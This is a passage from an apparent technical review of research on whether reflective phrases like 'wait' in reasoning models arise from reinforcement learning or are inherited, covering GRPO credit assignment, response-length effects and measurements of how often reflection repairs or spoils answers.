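| Reinforcement learning, where the starting model already used the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Starting model unreleased, so its own rate is unknown | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The clearest comparison is between two models trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which almost never writes "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained by zero-RL, reached 91.4% on MATH-500 and still wrote the word less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek's distilled version, fine-tuned on traces from R1, reached a similar 89.5% but wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens.

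In OLMo-3, the word occurred at most about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout the main stage of pretraining. After mid-training it occurred 4.03 times, and 88.6% of the occurrences opened a sentence. Kou and colleagues link the jump to the reasoning traces that the developers added to the mid-training data. But accuracy on MATH-500 also rose from 0.1% to 35.7% in that stage, so the word may have been rare earlier partly because the model could barely attempt the mathematics.

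They also tested the role of traces directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hardly ever writes "wait", on correct solutions whose sentences opened with the word. Sixty-four examples raised the rate of "wait" to 1.60 per 1,000 tokens, and 512 raised it to 7.52. When they removed the word from the same 512 examples, the rate stayed at 0.03. A few hundred solutions are thus enough to make the model use the word, but how reinforcement learning then changes that use depends on the training recipe.

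The zero-RL result has two qualifications. Kou and colleagues excluded released models whose published accuracy they could not approximately reproduce, a rule they adopted after some models had scored far below their published figures. The pattern holds in 22 of 23 runs without the rule, so the exclusions did not create it. The median accuracy gain of 42.9 points probably overstates what the models learned from reinforcement learning, because a base model's score depends heavily on the template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with the R1-Zero template and 69.0% with no template. Kou and colleagues measured each base model with the template used for its training run, so some of the gain comes from learning to use the template.

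General-Reasoner was the only zero-RL model that acquired the word "wait", and its base model alone can't easily explain why. That base, Qwen3-4B, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. When Kou and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 0.03. General-Reasoner's developers also applied their recipe to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, and that model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, just below the threshold. The outcome seems to depend on the base, the recipe and possibly chance, but single runs can't show how much each contributes.

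Most of this evidence is observational. The models differ in both data and training method, and the checkpoints show the stage of training at which "wait" appeared, but not which documents it came from. All the reinforcement learning runs trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on English mathematics with outcome rewards. Kou and colleagues mention a report of self-verification emerging during zero-RL in a model with a trillion parameters, but that report doesn't include how often the base model wrote "wait", so it can't show whether the marker was new.

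### A missing word and a missing behaviour

The Sea AI Lab group found reflection in nearly every base model, while Kou and colleagues found that many of the same models almost never write "wait". Both findings can be right, because the Sea AI Lab lists excluded "wait" and Kou and colleagues measured mainly that word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which appears in both studies, wrote "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens but produced all four patterns that Liu and colleagues described, using phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". Kou and colleagues did search for substitutes after zero-RL, but they used a fixed list of openers and acknowledge that the search would miss any other marker.

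A base model that rarely writes "wait" may still have some ability to correct itself. Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model wrote the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. Yet when Essential AI's researchers appended it to a flawed solution, checkpoints of the same model often went on to find the error. Conversely, a fine-tuned model that writes "wait" constantly may have copied the word without getting any better at correction.

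The evidence for R1-Zero, the model that began the argument, falls between these cases. DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected before reinforcement learning and could write "Wait, I'm overthinking", so training did not create the behaviour from nothing. But DeepSeek's own chart shows that "wait" was nearly absent early in training and frequent at the end, which looks more like General-Reasoner than like the 17 models that never began using the word. Nobody has published the rate at which DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait", so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit or made a rare phrase common.

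The same check is becoming harder to interpret for newer models. All four Qwen3.5 bases already write "wait", at rates from 0.93 to 1.96 per 1,000 tokens. The rate is 4.95 for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and 4.18 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base, both of which were pretrained partly on reasoning data. Finding the phrase in these models before reinforcement learning shows that reinforcement learning did not introduce it, but it may have come from another reasoning model's traces rather than ordinary human writing. Telling these sources apart requires checkpoints from before the reasoning data was added, which developers seldom release.

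## Explaining why the phrases increase or vanish during training

An outcome reward does not directly score reflective phrases. Yet "wait" becomes more frequent in some training runs, never appears in others, and in one experiment fell from a high rate to zero. These changes must be indirect effects of how the algorithm distributes credit across a response and how it changes the response's length.

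### How a phrase earns credit

The score that GRPO gives response *i* is called its advantage:

advantage of *i* = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Here *R*ᵢ is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the algorithm assigns this one number to every token in the response. In a correct response, the decisive step, a harmless mistake and the word "wait" all get the same positive value.

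Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a question and 9 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of +0.88 and each wrong one −1.13. Three of the 4 responses containing "wait" are correct, as are 6 of the 12 without it. The average advantage is (3 × 0.88 − 1.13) / 4 = +0.38 for responses with the word and (6 × 0.88 − 6 × 1.13) / 12 = −0.13 for those without. The update makes "wait" more probable in the places where it occurred, even if the three correct responses would have been right without it.

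A lead like this can easily be luck. If the word were unrelated to success, at least 3 of the 4 responses containing it would be correct in about 39% of such groups. In the other 61%, the word would score below zero and become less probable. Over many groups, these chance differences tend to cancel out.

The software draws each token at random, so among responses that share the same text up to some point, chance decides which continue with "wait". With enough samples, the credit at that point reflects how writing the word there changes the odds of success, which is how outcome-rewarded RL can strengthen a useful check. But a model rarely writes the same long passage twice, so a group of 16 seldom contains this comparison. The network also generalizes, so a word that helps solve hard algebra problems may spread to easy arithmetic.

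Kou and colleagues point out that this kind of training strengthens the link between the word and a useful next move, but not necessarily the link between an error and the word. They suggest that the rate could rise either because the model gets better at noticing errors and uses the word to report them, or because noisy credit reinforces a word that does nothing. They compare the second possibility to B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment on "superstition", in which pigeons repeated whatever they had been doing when food happened to arrive. If noisy credit is the cause, larger groups should reinforce fewer useless words because they make the credit less noisy. Kou and colleagues planned to test this but have not done so.

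Training can reinforce a phrase only when the model writes it. General-Reasoner's base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. At that rate, a training step with DeepSeek's batch of 512 responses, each 1,000 tokens long, would contain about one "wait". Whether the word becomes more common then depends on the rewards for a few responses, which may be why nearly all the runs that started without it also ended without it.

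### Why responses get shorter and then longer

In several small reproductions of R1-Zero, the average response shrank early in training and then grew sharply, and the researchers took the growth as the aha moment. Liu and colleagues examined this pattern by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A response earned 0 if the software could not read its answer, 0.1 if the answer was in the right format but wrong, and 1 if correct.

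Until step 88, the format reward dominated. The model could earn it just by finishing within the token limit and putting its answer between the required tags, so training suppressed long, wrong responses and the average length dropped. At step 88, the model began to earn the full reward by making more attempts at the puzzle, and correct responses became longer.

A reward of 0.1 for formatting can have so much influence because the advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale. If no response in a group is correct and half are in the right format, the well-formatted half scores +1 and the other half −1, just as if half were correct and half wrong. But if the group has 1 correct response, 8 that are well formatted but wrong, and 7 that are unreadable, the scores are about +3.8, −0.05 and −0.5, so good formatting alone no longer gets a positive score.

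Liu and colleagues conclude, mainly from the Countdown run, that training turns superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection, though it also produced more of the superficial kind as a side effect. They infer this change from the reward and the length of correct responses rising together, and did not classify the reflections before and after training. Countdown is also unusually well suited to effective self-reflection, because the puzzle requires trying one combination after another and the model can compare each result with the target. More retries in Countdown mean a longer search, which is different from finding an unnoticed error in a proof.

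Their second run trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems. Response length fell for about 1,700 gradient steps and then began to rise, but the total number of reflective phrases did not rise and fall with it. The run was still at an early stage when they published, but like the larger Qwen2.5 models that Zeng and colleagues trained, it is a counterexample to the idea that longer responses mean more reflection.

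Some of the growth may come from the algorithm itself. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length in tokens. In the example with 16 responses, each token of a 500-token wrong answer gets −1.13 / 500, or about −0.0023, while each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer gets about −0.0003. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this smaller per-token penalty for long failures pushes wrong answers to become longer. A failed response that repeats "wait, let me recheck" for thousands of tokens would likewise get only a small penalty for each repetition.

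To test the argument, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that removes the divisions by length and standard deviation. Under GRPO, responses kept lengthening even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO they did not, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Several open implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that other reproductions used, also divide by length.

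*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a model with 104 billion parameters. Responses stayed the same length when the researchers divided by length and grew when they summed over all tokens. The two results may be compatible, because without the division a long response carries more total weight. Responses should then lengthen if long ones succeed more often than short ones and shrink if they fail more often. The experiments also differed in model size and in the rest of the algorithm. In either case, response length depends on a technical choice unrelated to whether the model checks its work.

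Tang and colleagues found that a model's answers to simple questions kept getting longer during training, even though it already answered them correctly on its first attempt. A response limit of 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length compared with a limit of 16,000, but increased reward only marginally. They call this "length inertia". A similar effect may have contributed to the spikes in R1-Zero's use of "wait", which began at about the time its developers doubled the response limit.

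### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited phrase

Counting phrases per token removes most of the effect of response length, but the rates still rise during training in some cases and fall in others. The table gives Kou and colleagues' rates of "wait" per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500 for models that already used the word before reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
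| OLMo-3 7B base, zero-RL | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| MiMo-7B base, zero-RL | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| MiMo-7B after fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 3.77 | 6.65 |
| OLMo-3 Think 7B after fine-tuning and preference tuning | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| OLMo-3.1 Think 32B after fine-tuning and preference tuning | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after fine-tuning on traces full of "Wait," | 7.52 | 0 |

In the first run, the rate peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and had fallen to 12.4 in the released model. Sentences that opened with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common among the word's uses. Multiplying rate by sentence length suggests that the amount of text in these sentences grew by only about 30%, while the word became 2.5 times as frequent. Counting the word therefore exaggerates the growth, but the estimate doesn't measure how much checking the model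 did, because a check can continue into later sentences.

Whether training amplifies reflective phrases depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, which left out the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Among finished responses, "wait" ended at 0.93 times its starting rate. In the released run, it had reached 1.70 times its starting rate by the same step. Something in the recipe caused the difference, but they did not isolate what.

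The last row of the table continues the experiment in which fine-tuning on 512 solutions taught a model to write "wait", which Kou and colleagues call a transplant. After 400 steps of their GRPO recipe, the model never wrote the word in more than 3 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

The length limit could have explained the decline in "Wait,", because 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the 3,072-token limit and received no reward. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192. Among finished responses, the rate of "Wait," still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They conclude that the training penalized the word itself. However, the higher limit only reduced the pressure on length, since 23.3% of responses still hit it at the start of training.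 In another version, the solutions used "Next," instead of "Wait," to open sentences, and only 12% of the uses of "Next," remained after reinforcement learning. Much of the loss thus seems to affect any opener that fine-tuning has made unnaturally common, though "Wait," disappeared more completely.

The way training assigns credit may explain why the same recipe keeps a phrase in one model and removes it from another, though Kou and colleagues did not test this. The solutions were the same whether their sentences opened with "Wait," or "Next,", so "Wait" probably introduced ordinary steps more often than checks. On average, a word gains no credit if it doesn't help, and it loses credit if it tends to appear in failed responses. Between 15% and 20% of the fine-tuned model's responses were stuck in loops, which rarely end in a correct answer.

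Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove the word "wait". The OLMo-2 7B base model occasionally wrote it, but the instruction-tuned version never did, and later reinforcement learning did not bring it back. Zeng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on conventional worked solutions before reinforcement learning similarly suppressed more advanced reasoning behaviours. It raised accuracy quickly but limited what the model explored afterwards.

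### Behaviours that look new after training

Anyone who claims that training created a behaviour has to address the base-rate objection that the starting model may already have shown it at a low rate. Some evidence for acquisition is less vulnerable to this objection than the rest.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) examines why reinforcement learning on Countdown greatly improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while a Llama model of the same size soon stopped improving. Before training, Qwen already verified its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked back from the target (backward chaining), while Llama mostly did not. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed these behaviours, especially backtracking, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen. Wrong solutions worked comparably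 well, as long as they showed the right behaviours. Enriching Llama's pretraining data with text that contained such behaviours also helped.

These experiments support amplification. The behaviours had to be present before reinforcement learning could make much use of them, and fine-tuning or pretraining data could supply them. The result with wrong solutions also shows that examples of failed backtracking can teach a model the habit, and that reinforcement learning can later improve its use. This is compatible with the erased "Wait," in the transplant experiment, because the transplant taught an opening word, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' examples taught a way of working. Both studies used small models, and Countdown rewards backtracking more directly than most tasks do.

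Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in 2025 and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. In a much-cited example, they presented a response containing "wait a moment" as a case of reflection emerging during training. Kou and colleagues later tested the released model on MATH-500. Its accuracy was 76.4%, up from the base model's 35.8%, but both models wrote "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens, so Kou and colleagues call the example an isolated case. Their test may slightly undercount the word because, following the developers' settings, they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, which tends to exclude rare words. Still, a single printed response cannot show that a behaviour has become common or that the base model never produced it.

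The rise in verification and backtracking that Zeng and colleagues report in Mistral-Small-24B is better evidence, because they measured the starting model with the same method. The caveats about model-written labels and response length still apply, but neither is likely to explain a rise from almost none of the responses to about half. Training may still have amplified behavior that was already present but very rare.

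Zeng and colleagues also measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If training only made a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce, the base model should catch up at a large enough *k*. In Mistral-Small-24B, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead for values of *k* up to 128. They take this as a sign that training improved the model's underlying ability. Tang and colleagues raised *k* to 1,024 and found that pass@*k* rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase.

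Even 1,024 samples cannot separate a new ability from a very rare one. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 (1 − 0.9999^1024). If training raises its success rate to one in 100, that chance is practically 100%. The measure would count this as a discovery, although the base model could already solve the problem. It also counts only correct answers, so it cannot show whether reflection produced them.

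Tang and colleagues conclude that a large enough model doesn't need a hand-designed reward to develop self-verification and structured formatting. They trained a trillion-parameter base model by zero-RL, raising the limit on response length in stages from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after the first stage. They list self-verification among five behaviours that they say it developed spontaneously. With the 104-billion-parameter model, they had needed a hand-designed reward to bring out both self-verification and structured formatting.

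The comparison of sizes suggests that the same kind of training can produce checking in one model and not in a smaller relative. But the larger model may also have absorbed more habits of checking in pretraining, so the later training could have either amplified existing habits or created new ones. The base model's rate is missing, so the question remains open. Tang and colleagues write that pretraining sets a rigid upper bound and that reinforcement learning can only optimize within it, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the model discovered these strategies "from scratch". They trace other human-sounding lines, such as "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here", to internet discussions in the pretraining data.

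After the first stage of training, the researchers took the model's shortest correct solutions and had the model remove parts it classified as redundant, including repeated verification. They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. How often the finished model checks itself therefore depends partly on this editing.

One of their printed solutions, meant to illustrate structured formatting, also shows how checks can differ in value. The model derives a moment generating function, a formula that encodes the distribution of two random variables, *X* and *Y*. It then verifies that the formula equals 1 when both inputs are zero. Every valid moment generating function passes this check, but the formula would also pass if the model had swapped the two variables by mistake. The model next compares the formula with the known distribution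 of each variable separately, which could catch that error. The final formula is correct, so there was no error for either check to catch.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) tries to explain what improves when self-checking appears to emerge. It divides the model's behaviour into producing candidate answers and deciding whether to keep or revise them. It argues that reinforcement learning mainly improves the decision, while supervised fine-tuning fails to do so because it has no reward that favors good decisions over bad ones. The theory assumes that self-reflection emerges spontaneously after reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence that this happens. It also doesn't require the behaviour to be new, because a base model that already revises its answers, sometimes for the worse, could become much more accurate by learning when to keep them.

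*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests judgement as a separate task, in which the model verifies solutions by seeing either only the final answer or the whole chain of thought. As the models got better at solving problems, they also got better at judging from the answer alone, but they could get worse at judging from the full reasoning. This happened even though reading the reasoning gave more accurate verdicts in mathematics and programming than seeing only the answer. Grading a finished solution is a different task from catching a mistake while writing one, so the result doesn't settle what happens inside a trace.

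## Checking whether reflection after a first answer changes it

A more direct way to find out whether a model corrects itself is to compare its answers before and after it reflects. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this for eight reasoning models in *First Try Matters*. They found that the models seldom changed an answer after stating it, and that the accuracy of the first answer largely determined the accuracy of the last.

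### Extracting and labelling the answers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a response to a mathematics problem and number the lines of its reasoning trace.
2. Give the problem and the numbered trace to a language model, here OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and have it list every line that states a candidate answer. The prompt tells it not to solve the problem or judge the answers. It may only finish trivial steps, such as reducing 123456 to 456 when the problem asks for the last three digits.
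3. Mark each candidate answer as right or wrong with a program that compares it with the reference solution.
4. Treat the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and label it by how the two answers compare.

In the earlier example of 17 × 24 = 408, the possible labels are as follows.

| First answer, then next answer | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 408, 408 | Right to right | Confirmatory |
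| 398, 398 | Wrong to the same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| 398, 408 | Wrong to right | Corrective |
| 398, 418 | Wrong to a different wrong answer | Neither |
| 408, 398 | Right to wrong | Neither |

To check the extractor, four people examined the 426 candidate answers it had found in 100 responses. They agreed with 94% of its choices, both on whether the line stated an answer and on whether the extracted answer had the form the problem required. But they judged only the answers the extractor had found, so the check doesn't show how many it missed. If it misses an early wrong answer, the results won't include a later correction of that answer. Kang and colleagues also tried two language models with two prompts each, and all four combinations placed the first answer at similar points in the traces.

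The extractor's prompt also includes an instruction to record an answer each time the trace repeats it, even in a closing "therefore" or a box around the result. A model that writes "so it is 408" and then "the answer is 408" is counted as making one confirmatory reflection, although it checked nothing. The method therefore counts some repetition as confirmation and overstates how often models reflect.

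### What the eight models did

The eight models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1) and gpt-oss-20b, were trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four were trained on reasoning traces from other models. Each model answered problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the AMC (an easier American competition), Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of the 60 AIME problems, 4 to each AMC problem and 1 to each of the others, or 3,427 per model in total.

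In every model, more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

The models also tended to state more candidate answers on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 per response on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, and Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 and 4.0. Kang and colleagues infer that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, but this conclusion depends on measuring reflection by the number of answers. Qwen3-8B wrote more after its first answer on the harder problems, about 3,700 tokens on AIME 2025 compared with 2,300 on MATH-500, though this was a smaller share of the trace. In gpt-oss-20b, the number of candidate answers hardly varied with difficulty.

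### Choosing the denominator

Models may fix more than 2% of their mistakes even though under 2% of their reflections were found to be corrective. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 30 have a wrong first answer. It reflects 300 times in total, and 3 of those reflections turn a wrong answer into a right one. It never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Then 1% of its reflections are corrective, but it fixes 10% of its wrong first answers, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 73%.

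| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the model's reflection repairs an answer? | 3 of 300 reflections | 1% |
| When the first answer is wrong, how often does the model recover? | 3 of 30 wrong first answers | 10% |
| When the first answer is right, how often does the model spoil it? | 0 of 70 right first answers | 0% |
| How much does reflection add to the score? | From 70 to 73 right answers | 3 points |

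The first figure is useful for judging cost, because it indicates how much reflective text the model writes for each repair. It is a poor measure of the ability to correct errors, since it depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. If only 5 of the 100 first answers were wrong and the model repaired all of them, just 1.7% of its 300 reflections would be corrective. Someone asking whether a model catches its mistakes needs the repair rate, the share of wrong first answers that end up right. The last figure combines this with the spoil rate, the share of right first answers that end up wrong:

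change in accuracy = *w* × repair rate − (1 − *w*) × spoil rate

Here *w* is the share of first answers that are wrong. If a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, reflection raises its accuracy only if its repair rate is more than nine times its spoil rate.

*Cube Bench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning about a puzzle cube, defines an error-fix rate, the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects, and an overthink rate, the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. *REIN* (2026), which trains models to reflect and to abstain when unsure, reports the counts behind both rates. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong first answers (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). The net gain is at most 60 right answers in 3,201, or 1.9 percentage points, because the model may also have abstained on some questions it first answered correctly.

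Kang and colleagues' results look less bleak as a share of wrong first answers. Their appendix gives first and final accuracy averaged over the five problem sets, and the last two columns below are calculated from those averages. The recovery figure is the number of wrong answers made right minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of wrong first answers, so the true repair rate is at least as high.

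| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers recovered, net | Tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
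| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |

The token shares range from 15% to 41%, somewhat lower than the range in the paper's main text. The models recovered between 7% and 19% of their wrong first answers. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between problem sets. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, a net recovery of two thirds of its wrong first answers. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell slightly, from 53.3% to 52.1%.

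Some of the apparent recoveries may be extraction errors. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the program marks it wrong, and the real answer that follows looks like a correction. Where few first answers are wrong, as on MATH-500, a few such errors could account for much of the recovery. An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a rough check. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This shortened the traces by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5-point gain attributed to reflection by comparing first and final answers. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, less than the 5.2-point gain estimated from that comparison, so extraction errors may have exaggerated the gain there.

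The choice of denominator also complicates the results of *FoE* (2026), which divides traces into a first solution and later ones and argues that the first is usually the best. After a wrong first solution, between 75.4% and 82.8% of the later solutions were wrong too. The paper also reports that later solutions led the model from a right first solution to a wrong answer in up to 18.8% of cases, and from wrong to right less often. But the table of outcomes leaves out the cases in which the first and later solutions were both right. If the 18.8% is a share of the remaining cases, it overstates how often right answers are lost, because in a strong model the omitted cases are the most common. Leaving out those cases in *REIN* would raise its spoil rate from 0.9% to about 3%.

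### Training on traces with more reflection

Models trained on long, reflective traces do better than models trained on short ones, which is puzzling if reflection adds so little. To look for the source of the gain, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces with different amounts of reflection. They took problems that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had solved correctly and kept only traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting these traces at the first through sixth candidate answers and having the original model write a final answer from there. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so sets with longer traces covered fewer problems. The set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems, while the one cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

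The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With the Qwen3-8B traces, models trained on the most reflective set scored an average of 4.05 points higher than models trained on the least reflective one. The accuracy of the first answer accounted for 3.75 points of the difference and reflection after it for 0.3, although the models trained on the most reflective set wrote about 5,600 more reflective tokens per response. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from the first answer and 1.15 from reflection. Reflection's share of the gain therefore depended on the source of the traces, at about 7% for Qwen3-8B and 30% for DeepSeek-R1.

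Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces show the model several ways of solving the same problem, and that this variety helps it solve new problems on the first attempt. The experiment is compatible with this explanation but does not test it, and there are others. For example, the repeated derivations may give the model more practice at calculating correctly, even if they all use the same method. Comparing traces that re-solve a problem by a new method with traces that repeat the old one would help distinguish these two explanations.

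The other possibility is that the model learns to check its steps before it states any answer. The method would credit errors caught at that stage to the first answer. Extra checking would normally lengthen the text before the first answer, but the models used about the same number of tokens to reach it whichever set they trained on. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model could check more and write less of something else.

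The researchers also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Both had already learned from reasoning traces, so this wasn't zero-RL. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Kang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt.

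That fits the scores, but the model's ability to recover from mistakes may have changed even if reflection added nearly the same number of points. Suppose the smaller model's first answers were 60% right before training and reflection added 3 points, a net recovery of 7.5% of its wrong answers. If first answers then rose to 67.7% right and reflection added 3.1 points, the net recovery rate would be 9.6%. The remaining mistakes would probably also be harder to fix.

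Another experiment tried to teach models directly to correct their errors. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one Qwen3-8B trace with at least one corrective reflection and one in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the traces were corrective, then measured the probability that a trained model followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one. It was between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model. Neither model showed an upward trend as the share of corrective traces rose, and accuracy hardly changed.

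Training on examples of correction therefore did not make these two small models correct their errors more often. One reason may be that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the whole trace, including the mistake that precedes the correction. The result also weakens the inference that Chen, Pi and colleagues drew from their model's greater use of "I was wrong", since a model can be trained on thousands of successful corrections without getting better at correcting itself.

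### Confirming answers and overturning right ones

Comparing candidate answers misses the many reflections that affirm an intermediate step. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) also studied these in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They define a self-affirmation reflection as a redundant reflective step that affirms earlier content, often after a step that was already correct. They sampled solutions to 500 MATH problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and used a larger Qwen model to label which steps were reflections and which of those affirmed earlier content. Its labels matched human labels 80.6% of the time on 20 problems.

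The model usually gave "Wait" a lower probability when it began a self-affirming reflection than when it began another kind. The researchers therefore blocked "wait" wherever its probability fell below a threshold, which shortened responses from five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no loss of accuracy. These figures roughly indicate how much text the models could do without, but they are not the share of reflections that are self-affirming, because the threshold also blocks some other reflections and misses self-affirming ones that open with a different word.

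The study's own example shows that reflection can do harm when it affirms a first answer. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange 3 mathematics books and 5 English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. The model begins a check by treating each subject as a block, which leads to 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. It then writes "Wait" and returns to its first approach, in which the mathematics block has six possible positions. It gets 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The answer is wrong because four of those positions split the English books. In the printed excerpt, the reflection confirms the wrong answer and abandons a check that would have exposed it.

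Reinforcement learning may encourage redundant confirmation. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO and found the first sentence in each trace where a program could extract the right answer. During training, words associated with checking became more frequent both before and after that point. Successful responses also repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful responses to the same problem. Because GRPO credits every part of a response equally, it rewards the repetition along with the reasoning that found the answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose another cause. They suggest that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, and reflects excessively when its reasoning leads to a different answer.

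Sometimes a model reaches a correct answer or line of reasoning, then begins a needless self-reflection that changes the result to a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "Oops Moment". The team noticed it while applying zero-RL to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with the DAPO algorithm. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check..." after a valid solution, adds a restriction that isn't in the problem, and ends with the wrong answer.

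Yang (2026), a Peking University presentation of the team's work in *FIPO*, reports successful corrections in about 1% of all responses and Oops Moments in nearly 3%. The team labeled the traces by majority vote with gpt-oss-120b and verified the results with a second model. On these figures, reflection lowered the model's accuracy by about 2 points, while all eight of Kang and colleagues' models gained from it on average.

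The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kang and colleagues tested finished reasoning models, whereas Qwen Pilot collected responses during training. Their definitions also differ, because an Oops Moment can begin from a correct line of reasoning that hasn't yet produced an answer, which Kang and colleagues would not count as a change from right to wrong. The rates of 1% and 3% are shares of all responses. If half of the model's first answers were wrong, these rates would correspond to repairing 2% of the wrong answers and spoiling 6% of the right ones. A collection of striking self-corrections would not reveal the higher spoil rate, because it leaves out the failures.

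### What the comparison misses

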